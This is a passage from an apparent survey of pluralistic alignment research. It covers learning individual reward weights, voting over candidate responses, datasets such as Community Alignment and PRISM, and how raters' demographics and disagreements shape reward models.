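A model that fits people's values when developers train it can stop fitting them later. Freedman imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI had succeeded in building a system with the values of their time. If people used that system as widely as they now use language models, it would hold society to those values.

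Freedman's pipeline has three stages. The first learns shared reward functions and individual weights, as in *LoRe*, but allows negative weights. In the second, a language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a vote decides which one to give. The other models don't include a way to choose when everyone must get the same response. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, because similar responses don't split the vote, but developers can substitute another rule. In the third stage, new people answer a small selection of the original questions, logistic regression fits their weights on the existing reward functions, and their reward models join the jury pool.

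Freedman tested this with simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who had weights on six moral concerns such as care, equality and purity. The average weight on equality was −1.0 among the traditionalists, who made up three quarters of the sixteenth-century raters, and 1.2 among the progressives, who made up 70% of the twenty-first-century raters. The choice of jurors and voting rule could each substantially change the outcome.

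Refitting weights takes little work because the shared reward functions stay fixed, but this also limits which changes the pipeline can adapt to. If animal welfare made no difference to anyone's choices in the original data, the shared functions might not measure it, and the weights of new jurors who cared about it couldn't reflect that concern. The developer would then have to relearn the functions, which takes more work and is the step the pipeline is meant to avoid.

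### One anonymous answer, or two from the same person

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of known attributes. They prove that if each person answers only one question, or if developers don't record which answers came from the same person, the data reveals the population's average weights but not how much people differ. The average weights are enough to find the response with the highest average value.

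Suppose half of population A wants responses to be as direct as possible, the other half wants them as indirect as possible, and nobody cares about balance. In population B, half wants balance, half wants one-sidedness, and nobody cares about directness. Researchers ask about two pairs of responses, each with one response 5 points more direct than the other.

| | Pick the more direct response when it is also 1 point more balanced | Pick it when it is 1 point less balanced | One person's two answers |
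|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 50% | 50% | always match |
| Population B | 50% | 50% | never match |

If each person answers only one question, the populations look identical, no matter which question researchers ask or how many people take part. With a second answer from each person, researchers can tell the populations apart. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of weights, however many attributes there are. One comparison can also be enough if people say whether their preference is strong, which many datasets already record.

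The proof requires everyone's weights to have the same overall size, so nobody cares more than anybody else. Researchers must also be able to produce pairs of responses that differ by any combination of attributes, which is hard to do precisely with text. The main proofs assume that people answer consistently, though Ge and colleagues extend the results for comparisons to random choice models such as Bradley–Terry.

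The example also depends on people wanting opposite things. If everyone wants more directness and more balance, and answers consistently, asking each person one question can reveal how weights are distributed across the group. The share of people who pick P over Q is the share who give directness more than half the weight, and the share who pick P over R is the share who give it more than 0.583. Researchers could map the rest of the distribution by asking different people about different trade-offs.

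But a 50–50 split, like the earlier 51% majority, could come from firm, opposite views or from people answering almost at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that people have no preference but the form makes them choose. Opposite views call for personalising the model, random answers for averaging out the noise, and forced choices for asking for more information. Asking the same person twice helps separate lasting differences from noise. If two different people disagree 50% of the time, but one person's repeated answers differ only 10% of the time, the gap of 40 points comes from lasting differences between people. This assumes that people don't just remember their first answer, so researchers would need to wait before asking again. Letting people decline to choose shows how many had no preference.

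With the earlier budget of 10,000 answers, collecting two answers from each of 5,000 raters would raise the error limit by only about 5% compared with collecting one from each of 10,000. Two answers per person can describe the population, but a system still needs perhaps ten or more from one person to serve them well.

Raters' identities may be less important for finding the attributes. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) take the difference between the chosen and rejected option in each anonymous comparison, then find the directions in which these differences vary most. A new user's answers set the weights on those directions. They tested this on simulated driving and robot tasks, not on language. The differences would vary even if everyone had the same preferences, so some directions may reflect variation in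 the options rather than disagreement between people.

### Groups or individuals

A group's weights are averages, so they may suit some members badly. Suppose members' weights on directness follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. About 16% of members would then give directness less than half the weight and prefer Q, but a system using the group's weights would give them P.

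People in the same demographic group probably have quite mixed preferences. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) that demographic and ideological traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Narrower groups might agree more, but each would have less data.

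In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much three kinds of information about a rater helped a language model predict that person's ratings. The person's own earlier answers helped most, followed by a written profile of the person's values that a model had derived from those answers, and then demographic information. The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the answers, and grouping people by similar profiles explained their differences better than the most predictive demographic grouping did. Predictions from a profile are somewhat less accurate than predictions from the answers, but a person can read the profile and say where it is wrong.

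Groups are still useful when a new user has given no answers from which to learn weights, or when an online community needs one ranking for everybody. Members of a group can also discuss a shared position and defend it together. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues add that extreme personalisation can reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. They propose a small set of reward models in which the share of models that rate one response above another matches the share of people who prefer it. This requires no groups or identities, and the number of models depends on the desired accuracy, not the number of people. But infinitely many combinations of individual preferences fit the same anonymous data, so a model in the set need not correspond to any real group.

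Where each person can have their own response, the evidence favours setting attribute weights for each individual, with a group's average as a starting point until that person has given enough answers.

### Attributes that nobody can name

Learned attributes are hard to inspect because many different sets of them make identical predictions. Suppose a model replaces directness and balance with their sum and their difference (directness minus balance). P then scores 12 and 6, and Q scores 12 and −4.

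| | Weights on directness and balance | Weights on sum and difference | Value of P | Value of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Second group | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, −0.2 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

Each response gets the same value in both versions, so no amount of comparison data can favour one over the other. But they describe the groups very differently. In the first version, both groups want both qualities in different proportions, while in the second they agree completely about one attribute and want opposite things from the other. Any reversible mixing of the attributes also leaves the values unchanged if the weights change to match, so training the model again could produce a different set of attributes. The rules on weights in PAL and *LoRe* exclude the second version, because it needs a weight of −0.2, but they allow others.

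Barreto and colleagues suggest that each learned attribute can be interpreted as a criterion people use, and that the weighted sum should make each attribute's contribution easier to understand. Freedman is more cautious, calling the learned functions "not inherently interpretable". The table supports Freedman. Telling a user that attribute 17 has a large weight explains nothing, and if that attribute partly tracked a dialect or a political party, nobody would know to object. Users can correct their own weights by answering more questions, but they cannot challenge the shared attributes. Freedman's jury lets people inspect the votes, but not the reasons for them.

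A designer's list of attributes is easier to challenge than a learned set, but it may leave out attributes that matter to people. Chen and colleagues argue that people's preferences are more complex than the attributes designers choose, especially on subjective questions. A learned set could include a concern that no designer thought of, such as respect for religious belief, if it affects enough of the raters' choices. The reward-feature model did well without being given any of the 13 properties behind its users' choices, especially when it could learn 32 or more attributes.

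Developers still decide how many attributes to learn, which questions to ask and whom to recruit. When Barreto and colleagues trained on raters whose mix of tastes differed from the users', accuracy fell, though less than the pooled model's did. Freedman's experiment also uses a designer's list, because it asks the language model for candidate responses that vary along predefined moral dimensions. Learning the attributes therefore shifts influence from whoever writes the list to whoever picks the raters and questions, and outsiders may find that influence harder to notice.

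Developers could combine learned attributes with hand-written ones, such as safety or factuality, which Barreto and colleagues point out should be easy. Users could then set the named weights themselves and let their answers determine the rest. This would work only if the learned attributes didn't duplicate the named ones, since a user who turned down verbosity might still get long responses through an unnamed attribute that tracks length. Developers could also discover attributes in the data and then name them, as *What's In My Human Feedback?* does.

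## What's In My Human Feedback: finding which attributes people disagree about

A designer's list can leave out attributes that matter to people, and attributes learned from choices have no names. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, try to avoid both problems. They find how paired responses differ, have a language model name each difference, and estimate how much it affects people's choices. They apply this method to seven public datasets, including Community Alignment, which has enough answers from each person to show which attributes people weight most differently.

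### From paired responses to named attributes

The method starts with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. For each pair of responses, it subtracts one embedding from the other, leaving 1,536 numbers that describe how the responses differ but mean nothing to a reader. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild those numbers from a summary of 32 values. It can use only about four of the values for a typical pair, which pushes each one towards representing a single recurring difference, such as the use of emojis. A positive value means the first response has more of the attribute, and a negative value means the second does.

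To name each attribute, OpenAI's GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values and describes how the responses differ. The researchers repeat this with other pairs to get five candidate names, and a smaller model uses each name to judge 300 new pairs. They keep the name whose judgments correlate best with the autoencoder's values, and drop the attribute if that correlation isn't statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 attributes passed. The names are only rough guides, because with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average was 0.33. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on a name.

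The last step is a logistic regression for each attribute k:

P(first response chosen) = σ(α + β_k z_k + γℓ)

Here z_k is the autoencoder's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Since z_k measures how far the two responses differ on the attribute, β_k serves as the attribute's weight. Including ℓ keeps a general preference for long answers from inflating the weights of attributes that are common in long answers. But each attribute has its own regression, so its weight can still reflect other attributes that usually occur with it.

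Only this last step uses people's votes. The autoencoder learns its attributes from the text alone, unlike the reward-feature model, which learned its attributes from what raters disagree about. The autoencoder can therefore find attributes that nobody cares about and miss a rare one that matters a great deal to a few people.

### How much the attributes capture

The researchers tested how much information the attributes preserve by using them to predict people's choices and comparing their accuracy with that of an ordinary reward model. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a pair in which the first response won than to one in which it lost, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

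| Dataset | Attributes | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

Two thirds of the gain is a good result for a summary that uses about four values per pair. The exception is HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Even a model that used the full embeddings reached only 0.647 there, so most of the loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied. One likely reason is that the embeddings cover the responses but not the prompt, and a response can be right for one prompt and wrong for another.

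The attributes also resemble the reasons people give for their choices. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices, and a language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the attributes on which the responses differed. At least one attribute matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for attributes picked at random. The comparison tested only whether the topics matched, so an explanation that praised lists counted as a match for an attribute about avoiding them.

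### A vote can only reveal what the responses offer

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A preference is measurable if the paired responses differ on the attribute, and expressed if the attribute predicts which response people choose. If both responses in every pair treat religious belief with equal respect, z_k is always zero, and so is β_k z_k, whatever the weight. The data then can't show how much a person cares about respect, and recruiting more people won't help. If the responses differ in one pair out of 20, estimating the weight takes about 20 times as many choices as it would if they differed by the same amount in every pair.

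Whoever generates the responses therefore limits which attributes the feedback can reveal, probably without meaning to. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but if a model writes only secular replies, people's choices between them can't reveal this difference.

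A survey of 15,000 people and a test of 21 language models suggest that the problem is common. The survey asked 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses that reflected different values. These values varied along two scales, one from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when the models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of them gave answers that favoured secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses independently, on average at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time.

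Zhang and colleagues then told a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values", which raised the average to 60%. To test whether this made preferences easier to learn, they used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). An AI judge simulated a rater with a known preference by always choosing the response closest to a given value. The table shows how often a small Llama model trained on those choices beat its original version on that value. A result of 50% means training changed nothing.

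| Value the judge preferred | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Security | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Responses from one model asked for variety were more useful for training than independent responses from 21 models. Even a preference for secular responses was hard to learn from the independent responses, because they offered so little contrast. The figures are good evidence that the selection of responses available for comparison had limited what models could learn from training. They don't show that people would like the trained models better, because the same judge chose between the responses and graded the results.

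### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of request to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the five survey countries. Annotators chose among four responses at each turn of a conversation, first for prompts the researchers supplied and then for their own. In the first turn, three responses came from the request for diverse values and the fourth was the model's default. The researchers told annotators to follow their own opinion, not what a company might value. Half the annotators completed at least 26 conversations, enough to estimate personal weights.

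The annotators do not represent their countries' populations. All of them had to know some English, at least 74% in every country had completed post-secondary education, and people over 55 had trouble with the software. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or politics.

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to talk to the model about something related to their values, yet Movva and colleagues found different attributes in the two datasets. In PRISM, responses differed in tone and in whether the model engaged with a subject like abortion at all. In Community Alignment, they differed in content, such as whether they offered practical steps or a change of mindset, were optimistic or critical, or suggested luxury or budget options. Movva and colleagues attribute this to how each project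 generated its responses, which is probably the main reason, but the prompts differed too. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues supplied for Community Alignment left out politics, health and safety, where models are especially likely to refuse or hedge, so they would reveal little about how much caution people want on such subjects.

### What annotators disagreed about most

To measure disagreement, Movva and colleagues gave each annotator their own weight on each attribute and assumed that the weights for an attribute follow a bell curve around the average. The curve's standard deviation, or spread, shows how much people differ. These are the five attributes with the largest spread and one of those with the smallest. The 18% is the researchers' estimate, and the other shares are calculated from the bell curve.

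| Attribute | Average weight | Spread | Share of annotators on the minority side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts in plain prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
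| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Paragraphs were unpopular overall, but people differed about them nearly twice as much as about any other attribute. A pooled model would give lists to everyone, including the 18% who prefer paragraphs. A large minority doesn't always mean serious disagreement. In the last row, nearly 40% of annotators lean towards outdoor activities and the rest lean away, but they give the attribute so little weight that it rarely determines their choice.

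The results don't show that people disagree more about layout than about values, because layout matters for almost any prompt, while a person's views on religion or the environment matter for only some, and none of the supplied prompts were about politics. The analysis also used data from May 2025, before a second round of collection, and only the English conversations, which would leave mostly annotators in the United States and India.

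The weights annotators placed on spiritual reflections and sustainability varied significantly with their politics. Weights on paragraphs varied with age, gender and education, but not detectably with politics. These comparisons assume that everyone would score a response's attributes the same way. That assumption is safe for paragraphs and lists but less safe for "practical", since people may disagree about which response is more practical.

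One audience can also like an attribute that another dislikes. Movva and colleagues had a language model score 10,000 pairs from each dataset on a common set of attributes. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. The datasets contain different prompts and responses, so the audiences' tastes may not be the only cause of this difference. A developer who trains on the pooled datasets would still average away a preference that is clear in each one.

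The researchers then tested whether personal weights improve predictions. They started each annotator at the average weight for paragraphs, adjusted it using up to 16 of that person's conversations, and kept every other weight fixed. AUC on the person's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%. When they used only a few conversations, the gain was larger if they chose ones whose responses differed most in layout.

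This improvement is small, but it comes from a single attribute, and the average includes people whose tastes were already typical and pairs in which both responses had the same layout. The benefit to someone who dislikes lists could be much greater, because a chatbot that accounts for this can change almost every answer it gives them.

### When a negative weight means "off topic"

In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability had an effect of −34%, meaning that annotators chose a response that emphasised it over an equally long one that didn't about 33% of the time. A developer could easily conclude that the annotators disliked environmentalism.

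The examples that Movva and colleagues print suggest another explanation, which is that the request for diverse values led the model to bring up sustainability where few people would want it. When one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. When another asked how a beginner could build a website, the losing response began with the environmental impact of web hosting.

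A single weight cannot show whether people dislike a kind of content in general or only when it is irrelevant. Suppose responses with sustainability content win 70% of the time when that content is relevant to the question and 30% when it isn't. If it is irrelevant in nine pairs out of ten, those responses win 34% of the time overall, close to the observed rate, even though people like the content when it is relevant. A reward model trained on these choices might then give a response about home insulation a lower score for mentioning carbon emissions.

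Movva and colleagues add that hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to be the main cause, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. That figure seems to leave out people who gave no position. In the final dataset, 57% of all American annotators and 45% of all Indian annotators said they were centrist or left-leaning. Irrelevance may not be the whole explanation either. In a third example, a user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the losing response mentioned lower commuting emissions, which is at least on topic.

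One remedy is to redefine the attribute as mentioning sustainability when the question calls for it. Another is to let the weight vary with both the prompt, as ArmoRM's gate does, and the person. Both require data in which sustainability is sometimes relevant. The responses in a dataset limit which weights can be estimated, and its prompts also limit how those weights can be interpreted.

### Which weights people should be able to change

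Named attributes let a developer personalise some weights and fix the rest, which Movva and colleagues call selective personalisation. They suggest finding the attributes people disagree about, deciding which are acceptable to personalise, and collecting answers about those. Users could then get paragraphs instead of lists without the model also learning to agree with their politics. A system with unnamed attributes can't easily offer this, because nobody knows which weights to fix.

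Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue for limits on personalisation in *Personalisation within bounds*. Giving users complete freedom over tone and style makes a model more useful and creates few risks. Adapting a model to people's values is riskier because it could deepen polarisation across society. They propose three tiers of control. The law rules out some responses for everyone, companies add their own restrictions and requirements, and users choose freely within what remains.

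The LMArena data show why safety should not be up to each user. Refusing a request had an effect of −31%, and in the pairs where this attribute was strongest, the winning response had often complied with a toxic request. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes with the highest values on this attribute and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gets 25%, with no clear loss on other subjects. Personal weights on refusal would restore the unsafe behaviour for the people who most wanted it.

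But somebody has to decide which votes to reverse and which weights to fix. In one of Movva and colleagues' examples, a model refused a request for a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. Many readers would consider that harmless fiction. Kirk and colleagues accept that setting the limits is "inherently a normative decision", and leave open which principles should determine the restrictions in each tier.

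The line between style and values is also hard to draw. Offering spiritual reflections instead of practical details could be a matter of tone, but for a religious person who is grieving it may be the most important thing about a response. Fixing the weights on values gives everyone the developer's default, which isn't neutral. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the models' usual responses fell outside the range that most people preferred. With fixed weights, those people could change the layout of their answers but not the values in them.

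The evidence supports letting people adjust style. Values are harder, but a reasonable compromise is for a company to let people ask for a perspective and not infer one from their votes. This would avoid the profiling that Kirk and colleagues warn about, though they note that people can narrow their own outlook even when they choose deliberately. The company would still have to decide which perspectives to offer, a decision that public exercises such as Collective Constitutional AI are meant to give more people a say in.

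## The US–German rating study: groups that disagree about the scores themselves

When Movva and colleagues compared annotators' weights, they assumed that everyone would give a response the same attribute scores. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to score responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Some groups' scores differed noticeably from others', which is a problem for any system that uses the same scores for everyone and varies only the weights.

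### How the groups' scores differed

All the responses concerned gender. Ali and colleagues used a language model without safety filtering to answer prompts from datasets that include attempts to provoke harmful or biased output. They told the model to write some answers as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. Each participant read definitions of the attributes and rated five randomly chosen responses on a five-point scale. German participants received translations. The study collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, and about three people rated each response.

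People who rated the same response gave it different scores on an attribute about 85% of the time. Ali and colleagues used regression to estimate how scores varied with gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country. They report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a difference in odds, so if a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic, an otherwise similar man has a 45% chance. The table gives all the statistically significant differences in both forms.

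| Group | Compared with | Attribute | Difference in odds | Chance of agreeing, if the comparison group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | women | toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men | women | stereotypical bias | −21% | 44% |
| Conservatives | liberals | sensitivity | +28% | 56% |
| Conservatives | liberals | emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
| Black participants | white participants | sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
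| Black participants | white participants | emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Aged 51–60 | aged 18–30 | helpfulness | −41% | 37% |

Most of these gaps are modest. The researchers tested 70 differences, so three or four would probably have reached significance by chance even if no groups differed. Seven reached significance, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as each of these no more than about 1% of the time, so it is unlikely to explain them all. Country did not significantly affect ratings of any attribute, and neither politics nor ethnicity significantly affected toxicity ratings.

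### What models learned from the ratings

Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models' responses for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and to check whether each response showed emotional awareness.

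Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

The results for emotional awareness may seem backwards, because conservative and Black participants had seen more of it in the original responses. Perhaps raters who give many responses a high score provide less contrast for a model to learn from. Or GPT-4o-mini's judgments of emotional awareness may be closer to those of white and liberal participants. Two experts agreed with its judgments about 85% of the time on 50 responses, but the researchers didn't ask members of each group to rate the model trained on their group's ratings. The experiment therefore shows that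 the choice of raters changes a model, but not that training on a group's ratings makes the model better for that group.

How the researchers handled disagreement had larger effects. The table shows how much toxicity changed from the original models with different ways of combining the ratings.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
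| The most common rating for each response | −0.158 |
| One person's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the most common one, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Some of the benefit may come from having more data, since there were about three ratings per response and only about one response in seven had unanimous ratings. But averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves only one per response. An average partly reflects how high or low the less common ratings are. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the most common rating is 1 and the rounded average is 2. Averaging hides who disagreed, so its success isn't evidence that the resulting models serve minorities better.

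Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with agree or disagree. The researchers made the shorter scales by converting the five-point ratings, and they left neutral ratings out of the two-point version, so it also had less data. Training on emotional awareness and toxicity together reduced toxicity by only 0.159 and didn't clearly improve emotional awareness more than training on toxicity alone.

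### When different scores matter

A group can give different scores without wanting different responses. Suppose the members of group g add c points to the shared toxicity score t and spread their scores a times as widely, where a is positive:

t_g(x,y) = a · t(x,y) + c

If they give toxicity a weight of w, its contribution to the difference between responses y and y′ is:

w · [t_g(x,y) − t_g(x,y′)] = w · a · [t(x,y) − t(x,y′)]

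The constant c cancels out, so a weight of w · a on the shared score gives the same ranking as a weight of w on the group's own score. But c matters when a system applies a fixed limit. If a system rejects every response that scores above 4 for toxicity, and women score responses half a point higher than men, a response that men score at 3.8 gets 4.3 from women and is rejected only if the system uses women's scores.

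Changing the weights can't resolve the disagreement if groups rank responses differently on the same attribute. Suppose one group scores response A at 2 for toxicity and response B at 6, and another group gives the opposite scores. A shared score that follows the first group favours that group before anyone has chosen a weight, and a heavier penalty on toxicity moves the system further from what the second group wants. Reversing the weight would correct this pair, but the system would then also favour responses that both groups find toxic.

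The regression by Ali and colleagues estimates only an overall shift for each group, so it can't show whether groups order responses differently. Older research suggests that they sometimes do. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained swear words, five were in African American English and five expressed prejudice against Black people. More conservative participants rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) but the posts in African American English as more offensive. Scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs were more strongly correlated with ratings of the prejudiced posts (−0.51).

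Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a popular automatic toxicity detector. On prejudiced posts, its scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs. Anyone who used the detector would have adopted those people's view of the posts, probably without knowing it.

The gap changes direction with the content, so it can't come from adding a constant to every score. It could still arise if conservatives avoided both ends of the scale. The link with racist beliefs makes real disagreement the more likely explanation, but doesn't prove it.

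Opposite gaps can also cancel in an average. Ali and colleagues found no overall political difference in toxicity scores, but their model had written some responses from a patriarchal viewpoint and others to promote equality. If conservatives rated the patriarchal responses less toxic than liberals did and the egalitarian ones more toxic, the regression could show no difference. Estimating a separate political effect for each kind of response would test this.

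*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to separate how people use a scale from how severe they think a violation is. The method compares a group's scores with yes-or-no judgments, either from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the rest of the crowd. One measure checks whether the responses a group scores higher are more often violations, and another checks how well the scores separate violations from other responses.

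For example, trained raters might flag 20% of the responses that a group scores 1, 50% of those it scores 2 and 80% of those it scores 3. In that case, the group avoids the top of the scale but broadly agrees with the trained raters about which responses are worse. If the trained raters instead flag half the responses at every score, the group's members either judge severity differently or answer carelessly. Researchers still have to choose whose judgments to use for the comparison, and guidelines favour the views of whoever wrote them.

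### Evidence that people also differ in weights

People who disagree about scores can also differ in their weights. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants about weights directly in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Before talking to any model, participants moved a slider to show how strongly they agreed that various attributes were important. The software recorded a number from 0 to 100 without showing it to them.

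Most participants considered factuality, fluency and helpfulness important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about whether a model should align with values. Those ratings averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, and nearly followed a bell curve, so about one participant in six would have rated alignment with values below 28 and another one in six above 80.

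These differences in stated importance are large, but alignment is a hard attribute to score. If it means matching the user's own values, people with different values will score the same response differently, and no shared score can represent alignment for all of them.

In the same survey, 332 of the 1,500 participants added attributes of their own. Some wanted a model to sound human and others wanted one that "doesn't pretend to be human", a difference that positive and negative weights could represent. Several asked for unbiased answers. One of them wanted information even if it hurt people's feelings, and another wanted a model that wasn't biased in a "woke-like manner". These two might give "unbiased" the same weight and still disagree about which responses are unbiased.

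After each conversation, participants rated how well their preferred model had done on each attribute and how much that attribute had influenced their choice. Both ratings correlated only weakly with the importance they had stated at the start. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to state preferences in the abstract, that the models may not have offered what they wanted, or that the topic may not have made the attribute relevant. For example, a person can care about safety but never discuss anything dangerous. So if a chatbot asked new users to set their attribute weights before they had tried it, their answers could be poor predictors of what they would choose.

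Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed the same two countries as Ali and colleagues. In March 2024 they asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans how important four features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7. The last two columns show each feature's relative weight, calculated as its average rating minus 1, divided by the country's total.

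| Feature | US average | German average | US share | German share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | 5.14 | 28.3% | 26.5% |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 | 26.2% | 27.5% |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | 25.6% | 24.0% |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 | 20.0% | 22.0% |

Americans rated every feature higher on average, but a ranking by weighted sum depends only on relative weights. Each feature's share of the total weight differs by at most 2 percentage points between the countries, so one set of average weights for these four features would suit both about equally well. Individuals within each country differed much more from one another than the country averages did.

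Women rated safety about half a point more important than men did, after controlling for other factors. In the study by Ali and colleagues, women also gave higher toxicity scores. Either difference could lead women to choose safer responses more often than men do.

### Disagreement about everyday requests

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement in two datasets that consist mostly of ordinary requests rather than ones about race or gender. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses, and 39% of the pairs drew conflicting preferences. In HelpSteer2 the share was 24%, including examples that the public version left out because raters disagreed too much. Neither figure counts pairs on which people had only slight preferences or none.

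The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified the likely causes of disagreement. One pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

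Weights or target scores suit disagreements about length, because people can agree on how long two responses are and still prefer different ones. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other had 53.

When a request is unclear, the model should ask the user to clarify. For example, when a user told a model to pretend to be a database server, one response described the server and the other imitated its command line. Which response is better depends on what the user meant. Taste in poetry is closer to a disagreement over scores, because two people who care equally about good writing may disagree about which poem is better written.

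This is good evidence that adjustable weights could settle many everyday disagreements. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues inferred the causes of the disagreements without asking the annotators, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about those causes (0.59 and 0.58 for the two datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement). A difference in length is also easier to see than a difference in values, so the researchers may have missed cases where people preferred the longer response for what it added.

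They also found that ordinary reward models are nearly as decisive about divisive pairs as about pairs that annotators agree on, even when training includes every annotator's choice. A model they trained to predict a range of rewards for each response was much better at recognising divisive pairs. A chatbot could use such a model to decide when to ask what the user wants, although the range alone doesn't show which attribute people disagree about.

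### Values that people can't compare or won't trade

A weighted sum can fail even when everyone agrees on the scores. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that giving each option a single number assumes a person can always compare two options. They give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither country without considering them equally good.

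Improving one option slightly shows the difference. If the two countries were exactly equal for this person, an extra $10 a month in one of them would settle the choice, but many people would still be undecided. No weighted sum can represent this, because if two totals are equal, any improvement on an attribute with a positive weight breaks the tie.

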